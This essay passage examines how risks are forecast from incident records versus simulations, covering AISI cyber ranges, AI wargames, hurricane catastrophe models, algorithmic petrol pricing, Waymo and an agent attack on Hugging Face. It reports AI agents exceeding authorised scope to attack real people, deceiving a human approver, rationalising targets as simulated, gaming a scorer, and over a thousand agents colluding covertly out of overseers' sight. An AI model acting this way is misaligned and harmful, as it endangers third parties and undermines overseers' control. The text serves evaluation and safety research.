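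Many real attackers adapt slowly, so recent attack frequencies can be useful. Criminals keep using a method for as long as it pays, and some companies leave well-known flaws unfixed for years. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses data on recent attacks to make daily estimates of the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. This approach is probably the best answer that advocates of hazard databases have to the problem of adaptation. It works less well when attackers become much more capable, because past attacks are then a poor guide to what they can do.

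### Chaining steps together

A cyber range can show whether an attacker can use techniques in a workable order, recover from mistakes, and realise that a password found on one machine also works on another, because the attacker has to reach a goal in a working network. A technique library can't show this, though it might show that the attacker knows how to carry out each of thirty techniques.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude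 Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI also gives models separate tasks that each test a specific skill, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. If the range consisted of 32 such tasks in a row and a single failure ended the attempt, the model would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Presumably many of the steps are easier than an expert-level task, and the model can retry a failed step, which made a large difference in the earlier example of a five-step attack. But nobody could have predicted from the 73% figure that the model would succeed in three of ten attempts.

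AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result for GPT-5.5 of two in ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, their results would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

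In April and May, the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software. The models began with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Neither range includes a defender who could become more alert after each of the attacker's failures, which more than halved the attacker's chance of success in the five-step example.

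### A range with better defences

AISI later spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

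AISI's earlier ranges contained a route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so nobody could have written down the winning steps beforehand. The models did something the designers didn't expect, but this was partly because the designers had made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

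Zero Energy's defences were still incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had software that automatically protects individual computers, but neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. The network was small and had no real users. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category. The perfect score on Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of rapid improvement, but a poor estimate of how often an attack on a real company would work.

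Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, drew a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Engadget, the NCSC also advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Haigh's recommended precautions, such as fixing flaws quickly and keeping tested backups, were all familiar, so the old lists of what to protect against were apparently still sound, even though the estimates of likelihood needed updating.

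### Actions nobody asked for

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. It gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

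Unlike most incident registers, these records include the total number of runs, so they can be used to calculate incident rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used material it had left behind. An early incident may therefore have made later ones more likely, as in the aftershock model, and 21% may overstate the rate for an agent working alone.

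AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This resembles the drift that Leveson describes, except that the decision stayed the same while the models became more capable.

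A sealed range would have been safer, but it would have missed these actions because it contains no strangers to deceive. One compromise is to simulate the outside world too. In tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release, AISI used a simulation that included software projects and developers outside the scope of the task. The model completed an unrequested attack on this software in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

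GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the 29.2% would probably have been lower with one present. But companies that run agents overnight may well leave them with nobody to ask.

OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's result seems to contradict this, but the two could both be right if the newer model behaves better on ordinary tasks and worse on a difficult security challenge. The 29.2% also counts completed attacks, so it depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. (Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also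 found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.)

AISI says information from past incidents was valuable for this kind of testing. The July records showed which behaviour to look for, and the simulation could then measure how often other models did it, without endangering anyone. But it also says a full assessment has to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical question.

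### Models that recognise a test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the GPT-6 Astra result. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave better than usual to pass what it takes to be a safety test, or worse than usual because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Let s be the share of runs in which the model believes that it is in a simulation, a its rate of attack in those runs, and b its rate when it believes the situation is real. Then

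observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

and b is what we want to know. Suppose the observed rate is 29.2% and s is 80%. Then b could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the runs in which the model was fooled are too few to constrain the answer. If the simulation is more convincing and s is only 20%, b must be between 11.5% and 36.5%. These are Manski bounds, as in the example of the hospitals that didn't reply. Greater realism makes them narrower.

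Researchers could narrow the range further if they knew what the model believed in each run, but the model may not write its beliefs down. Making a simulation convincing is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

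A model's false belief that it is in a simulation can cause harm as well as spoil a measurement. Anthropic describes separate incidents in which testers told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models therefore had good reason to think their targets were imaginary. It was less clear what the agents believed in AISI's July test, and AISI called the evidence mixed in its first account.

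AISI later tested this by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the point of the attack, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because honest confusion should sometimes produce errors in both directions.

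This is useful evidence that better information would not have prevented the attack. It leaves some doubt about the cause, because the edited summary may not have changed the model's belief. The model would keep attacking if it didn't care about harming real people, or if it still didn't believe they were real. These two problems would need different remedies.

Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0–13%. The replays are a good way to compare models because each starts from the same situation. Most ordinary tasks never reach such a point, so the 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack someone during one.

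### Language models in wargames

Wargames test whether players choose to escalate a conflict. Military planners have long used them to explore how a crisis might develop, with people playing the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) replaced the people with language models. Eight copies of one model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. Another language model described the consequences.

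The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated conflicts at least some of the time, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. A government would be unlikely to choose it as an adviser. The models are all now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

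*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, made that comparison. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the same scenario separately. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between imaginary team members, who agreed with each other far too readily.

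The researchers also gave the simulated players different personalities, but found no statistically significant difference in behavior between teams of pacifists and teams of aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a language model to stand in for a particular leader, because the game would produce much the same result whoever the leader was. Broad agreement with the experts' average choices could easily hide this problem.

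Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents in a real war.

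In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models never used any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, including surrender. They also deceived each other, building trust with honest announcements before acting against what they had announced.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious and never won. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it won 75% of the time and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have called it the safest of the three models. Each percentage comes from only a handful of games, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. It also fits the evidence from simulated markets that the same model can behave very differently under different rules.

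The 95% figure describes Payne's game and is not an estimate of the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne chose the possible actions, the rate of accidents and the rewards for winning, and a game with other rules might produce a much lower figure. The players also had no citizens and lost nothing when a city was destroyed. Like AISI's agents, they may have behaved as they did because the situation was recognizably a game.

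These games are evidence about human leaders only if the models play like human experts, and human experts in a game decide as leaders do in a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues tested the first assumption and found that it holds only partly. The second is very hard to test, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The games are more useful to a government deciding whether to let a language model advise its generals, because they test the models directly. They show that current models can recommend nuclear use, and that a change as small as a deadline can make this more likely. The government would still need to test the model with its own staff, who might ignore the advice.

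### The Bank of England's 2027 test

Financial regulators plan to test the human response missing from AISI's ranges. In May 2026, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* warned that current models could already exceed a skilled practitioner's abilities in cyberattacks, at greater speed and lower cost. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England concluded that recent advances in AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and disrupted services.

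The Bank will now include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how financial firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A test like this can assume that an attack has succeeded, so nobody has to estimate how likely that is. It can then examine how long customers would be unable to make payments and what staff would do in the meantime.

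The test will show little about adaptation if the Bank writes the whole scenario in advance, because the imaginary attacker won't be able to change its plans when a firm blocks it. In the Bank's existing CBEST scheme, hired testers attack a firm's live systems and can adjust as they go. But CBEST covers one firm at a time, and a capable AI model could help criminals attack many at once.

The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how the financial authorities would coordinate their responses to simultaneous cyber incidents. Suppose ten banks each plan to call the same specialist company after a cyberattack, and the company can help only three clients at a time. Each bank's plan would pass a separate inspection, but if all ten were attacked on the same morning, seven would be left waiting for help.

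## Predictions compared with what happened

The Bank of England's exercises can show how banks would cope with an imagined attack, but not whether a real attack would unfold that way. To learn that, researchers have to compare a prediction with a real event. Four cases allow at least a rough comparison: a hurricane, petrol prices, driverless cars, and an attack by AI agents.

### Hurricane Andrew

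Hurricane Andrew struck Florida just south of Miami on 24 August 1992. According to AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later*, it was the first major hurricane to hit the state in 17 years, and it became the costliest natural disaster in US history up to then.

Most insurers estimated hurricane risk from what past storms had cost them. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, also looked at each client's share of the market, as a former catastrophe modeller recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, had cost about $4 billion. Insurance & Technology reports that people in the industry believed no hurricane could cost them more than $7 billion, partly because they treated Charleston as a typical large city.

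Karen Clark had founded a company called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to offer a different method, the catastrophe model. The modeller uses a catalogue of past hurricanes to estimate how often storms reach each stretch of coast and how much they vary in strength, size, speed and direction. A computer then uses those estimates to simulate thousands of years of new storms and calculates the wind speed at each insured address. A damage curve for each type of building converts the wind speed into a repair cost, and the terms of the policy determine how much the insurer pays. The model therefore treats hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately, while a list of past losses combines them.

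Suppose 30 hurricanes hit a coast in 90 years. Three were very strong, and two others landed near the largest city. If strength and location are independent, a very strong storm should hit the city about once in 450 years (1/3 × 1/10 × 1/15), so 10,000 simulated years should contain about 22 such hits. An insurer that relies on its loss records, which contain no such hit, may conclude that one can't happen.

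Old loss figures also go out of date as people build more houses. A senior modeller at AIR later estimated that the same storm would cost $57 billion, because its path contained much more property.

Clark ran her model soon after Hurricane Andrew made landfall and faxed the result to her clients, about 30 companies, mostly London reinsurers. One client bet her five pounds that the loss wouldn't pass $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022). A Lloyd's underwriter asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could cost. In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark says she waited a few hours to release the figure because she didn't fully believe it.

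The insured loss was about $15.5 billion, and 11 insurance companies became insolvent. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) puts the industry's early projections in the mid-single-digit billions, less than half the actual loss. AIR's figure was $13 billion, but accounts differ on what that figure meant. Clark recalls telling clients that losses could exceed $13 billion, while Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the firm, describe it as the top of the estimate. If they are right, the actual loss was 19% above the highest figure AIR gave.

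AIR made this prediction after the storm had struck but before anyone knew the losses, so the modellers already knew where it had landed and how strong it was. The prediction's success is good evidence for the parts of the model that turn wind into claims. It is much weaker evidence that the model had the right frequency for such storms, because one hurricane can hardly test a claim about what happens once in several centuries. Clark (1992) did argue, in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, that the damage should have surprised nobody and that Andrew was far from the worst storm possible.

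Most of these accounts also come from people who sell catastrophe models. Success may have made their customers careless too. By 2016, PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) was warning that insurers had become far too comfortable with the models, whose estimates could give "a false sense of security" just as the old methods had. (That article promotes a newer method, with a chart from Clark's later company.)

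Hurricane Andrew in 1992 supports combining a record of past storms with a probability model, which did better than reading risk directly from a list of losses. The case is often used to argue for simulation, but a model of this kind is mostly Monte Carlo propagation, in which random storms pass through a fixed calculation. Its builders also depended on a good catalogue of past storms. The case offers no evidence about whether analysts need to simulate feedback, because a hurricane doesn't change course when insurers raise their premiums, and a house doesn't react to its neighbour's roof blowing off.

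### Petrol prices in Germany

Feedback is central to pricing software because each program's best price depends on what its rivals do. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, so researchers can see what happened when many began using such software in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first had to work out which petrol stations used algorithmic pricing, because nobody had published a list. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for weeks in which a station abruptly changed how often it adjusted its price, or how quickly it responded to rivals, the price of crude oil or the weather. If at least two of these four measures showed their sharpest change within four weeks of each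 other, they classed the station as an adopter. By this test, about 20% of stations adopted algorithmic pricing, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt new software may also have better managers, who would have raised profits anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office's decision shouldn't depend on the skill of one local manager, although it could coincide with other head-office changes.

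Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15% on average, but margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins didn't change if only some of them adopted, and rose by almost 40% if all did. The estimate of this last effect has varied between versions of the research. An early working paper gave 28%, a 2021 draft gave 38% (3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank), and a talk by one of the researchers, advertised by the Marketing Science Institute (2024), gave 30%.

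Past prices would have given an analyst in 2016 no reason to expect this. Legal scholars and competition authorities had already named the hazard, so a good catalogue could have included it, but not where it would occur or how large it would be. In the closest recorded incidents, the programs had not learned to keep prices high. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook up to $24 million, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They made the same error as the two imaginary booksellers. British poster sellers had also used pricing programs to carry out a price-fixing agreement.

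Simulations had shown programs doing this. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a review by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), traces such experiments back to at least 2008, though the best-known one, by Calvano and colleagues, appeared in 2020. The simulations used no German data, so comparing them with the German market is a fair test of whether simulated collusion resembles real collusion. But nobody had used them to forecast German margins, and the petrol researchers chose some of their tests with Calvano's results in mind.

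The broad pattern matched the predictions. In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. When two rivals both used the software, a station became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. We would expect this if the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

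The timing in the simulation did not match what happened at the German stations. Calvano's programs needed about a million periods to settle on high prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that the stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that rate a million periods would take 114 years. The programs were slow because they had so many scores to learn. With 15 possible prices for each of two firms, there are 225 situations, and each has a score for every possible price, making 3,375 scores. Trying each one 20 times takes 67,500 periods, and the programs can't learn to collude while their rivals are still choosing prices at random.

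Frick replaced the earlier algorithms with a newer kind that treats similar prices, such as $1.60 and $1.61, as related, so it can learn about both at once. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes, which is still slower than the German stations. The punishments it learned made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of tests. Real software trains on past sales before setting any prices, which gives it a head start. However, Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which collusion learned during training broke down when the programs moved to a different market. They also report little evidence that firms use the type of algorithm that most simulations test.

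There are several other explanations for the higher margins:

- The software might simply predict demand better. This would presumably help a station with no competitors too, and those stations saw no increase, which makes it the weakest of the rival explanations.
- Stations may have bought the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. A shared program could coordinate prices without each station's copy learning anything about punishment.
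- The programs might make similar mistakes as they experiment with prices, or react to each other so fast that undercutting no longer pays, even if nothing resembling collusion has developed.

The researchers can't tell which stations shared a program, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that they couldn't observe learning inside the algorithms. The paper's theory allows for "naive" collusion, in which prices stay high without the threat of punishment.

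Evidence from another industry makes the shared-program explanation more plausible. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studied companies that use bidding software to sell electricity from large batteries. Where one provider's software controlled roughly 30–70% of the batteries that could affect the price, it bid as if it took account of its other customers' profits. The researchers found no such effect below 30%. A regulator who knew which companies used which software could watch for this threshold without running a simulation, so a good register of shared components would be valuable. The petrol study shows that interaction between pricing programs can matter in a real market, but it doesn't confirm that the simulations had the right mechanism.

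### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars have the advantage of knowing how many miles the cars drive and having good records to work from. A scenario database lists traffic situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and developers run the car's software through each one at many speeds and distances. In 2007, the American road safety agency sorted nearly all crashes between ordinary vehicles into 37 types, which suggests that a manageable list can cover most of what goes wrong.

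Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has combined such records with simulation. In 2021, its researchers reported reconstructing 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 32 crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another car hit it from behind.

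These results implied that Waymo's cars would be much safer than human drivers, and Waymo published them before it had driven enough miles to check. Crash data from the road have so far been consistent with that prediction. Waymo's researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo employees carried out both studies, but American companies have to report driverless crashes to regulators, so outsiders can check much of the crash data.

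This still doesn't test the claim about fatal crashes. US traffic deaths occur at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles driven, so less than one death would be expected over that distance with human drivers. The reconstructions also covered only crashes that human drivers had already had, so they left out any kind of crash that a driverless car might cause but a human wouldn't.

A more surprising failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some for a long time, and blocked other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening. According to Waymo, its software treats a dark traffic light as a junction where everybody has to stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that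 it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind.

Suppose five workers answer requests for help from cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer ten a minute. If cars send three requests a minute on an ordinary day, almost none wait long. If a power cut raises this to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. The stationary cars may also block others, which then need help too.

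A test of one car at one dark junction would have found almost nothing wrong, because every car was being careful and a crash rate doesn't include cars that stand still. But an analyst could also have foreseen the problem without simulation. In August 2023, several driverless cars from a rival company, Cruise, blocked streets in San Francisco. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, which delayed its communication with the cars. An analyst who read about that incident could have asked what else might make every car need help at the same time. Answering that question would have required a register that described the cause well, and then a simple calculation. Waymo mentioned no earlier forecast of this kind in its explanation of the power cut.

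### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigate how the agents had behaved. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received over a thousand transcripts.

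OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had instead communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had an impossible task, so they looked for ways to trick the program they thought would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

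The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment, such as sending everyone a message to hold, though they sometimes ignored these rules and got in each other's way. The group achieved things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time.

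Catalogues had already listed the general hazard. The MIT repository included multi-agent risk, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned in February 2025 that language models might learn to communicate secretly. The paper described models that are allowed to talk and hide a second message inside an innocent one, whereas OpenAI's agents were not supposed to talk at all. An analyst using these catalogues would have known to worry about collusion between agents, but not that it might involve a thousand agents working on separate tasks.

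The public record seems to have contained no close precedent. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) calls the coordination unprecedented. In AISI's tests the same month, one agent left messages that later agents used, and nobody noticed them until afterwards.

OpenAI's private records did contain a precedent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and an internal team saw similar activity later that month. The leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know what it meant. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one training run. The information existed two months before the attack but had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI searched with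 the benefit of hindsight, having improved its monitoring software to look for what the agents had done in July.

No published simulation appears to have shown this behaviour beforehand, though some had shown parts of it. Language models had kept prices high without exchanging messages, and the agents in the fishing experiment had persuaded each other to limit their catch. But in those studies, researchers had deliberately put the agents in a shared setting and told them about it. The studies did not test whether agents that were supposed to be separate would look for each other.

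Testing agents individually would probably have missed the danger too. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, but nine in ten would join one that already existed. A test of 100 agents in isolation would have only a 1% chance of including one that starts a board, and the others would have no board to join. If the company launched 20,000 agents, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would start a board. In the real case, one agent's rare action changed what was normal for the rest. During the main part of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% quickly took part.

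OpenAI believes that the habit of communicating began in training where agents were meant to work together, and spread to situations where they were not. The tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. So OpenAI could have known about several of the contributing factors separately: tasks that might be impossible, agents that rarely gave up, and an earlier case of agents exchanging notes. As at Three Mile Island, the hard part was foreseeing how these factors would interact. A simulation with many agents and some impossible tasks might have revealed this, but only if the researchers had thought to give the agents a way to communicate.

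### How insurers deal with sparse data

Insurers now have to price the risks of AI agents without a record comparable to 90 years of hurricanes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most haven't yet done so. Their exposure is mostly "silent", meaning that existing policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes cover AI agents because nobody excluded them. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions, which protects the insurer but leaves its customers without cover. The report's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and his co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

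Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can start with a little cover for AI agents and expand as they learn from claims, as they usually would with a new product. The length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so by the time an insurer has three years of claims, most will concern systems far less capable than the ones it is insuring.

They propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of past claims. Suppose a company's agent will handle 50,000 refunds a year. In 10,000 test cases it makes two serious errors, and an error costs $3,000 on average. The expected loss is then

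50,000 × 2/10,000 × $3,000 = $30,000

a year. With only two errors to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $4,000 to $108,000, and that assumes the test cases resemble real customers. Customers who learn how to trick the agent will not stay like the ones in the test. But an insurer can repeat the test whenever the company changes its model, which it could never do with old claims.

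This method prices each customer separately, but Trout and colleagues worry more about many customers claiming at once. Three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. As with the company whose 1,000 agents all ran on one model, an insurer could have ordinary costs in an average year and still face hundreds of claims at once if a provider's model failed. Those claims might bankrupt it, as Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers.

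Catastrophe models would be the natural tool here, but the report lists catastrophe models for AI among what the industry still has to build. It calls for formal scenarios that include the failure of a shared provider and harm from many agents interacting. Until these exist, it recommends that insurers refuse to cover losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the AI model. This is prudent for insurers, but it leaves customers uninsured for the losses they would find hardest to bear.

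Insurers can add to a disaster's losses by withdrawing coverage, so copying the hurricane models would also be inadequate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. A model that only added up claims would leave out most of that loss.

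The report also recommends that insurers pool their incident data and require a technical investigation before they settle a major claim. Insurers are well placed to collect this data because a company that wants to be paid has a reason to report what happened. Their records would still leave out harms that nobody insures, including most of the slow and diffuse ones that public registers already miss.

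### How much four cases can show

People remember Hurricane Andrew, the San Francisco power cut and the Hugging Face attack because they were surprising, so these cases were likely to make past records look like a poor guide. Years in which an insurer's old loss figures worked well get little attention, and so do simulations that predicted disasters that never happened. Without a count of these false alarms, nobody can say how often a simulation's warnings are right.

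Four cases would be too few to show whether simulation or records predict better, even if the cases had been chosen at random. If the two were equally good, simulation would still do better in all four one time in 16. It also did not clearly do better in all four. The hurricane model included little interaction, the petrol simulations got the timing wrong, and no known simulation predicted the stalled taxis or the attack. Nobody published a numerical forecast from a model with interacting parts before any of the four events.

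The cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, but they can't establish how often records fail or how often simulation would do better. To measure those rates, researchers would have to choose events before knowing how they turn out, publish each method's predictions, and keep failures as carefully as successes.
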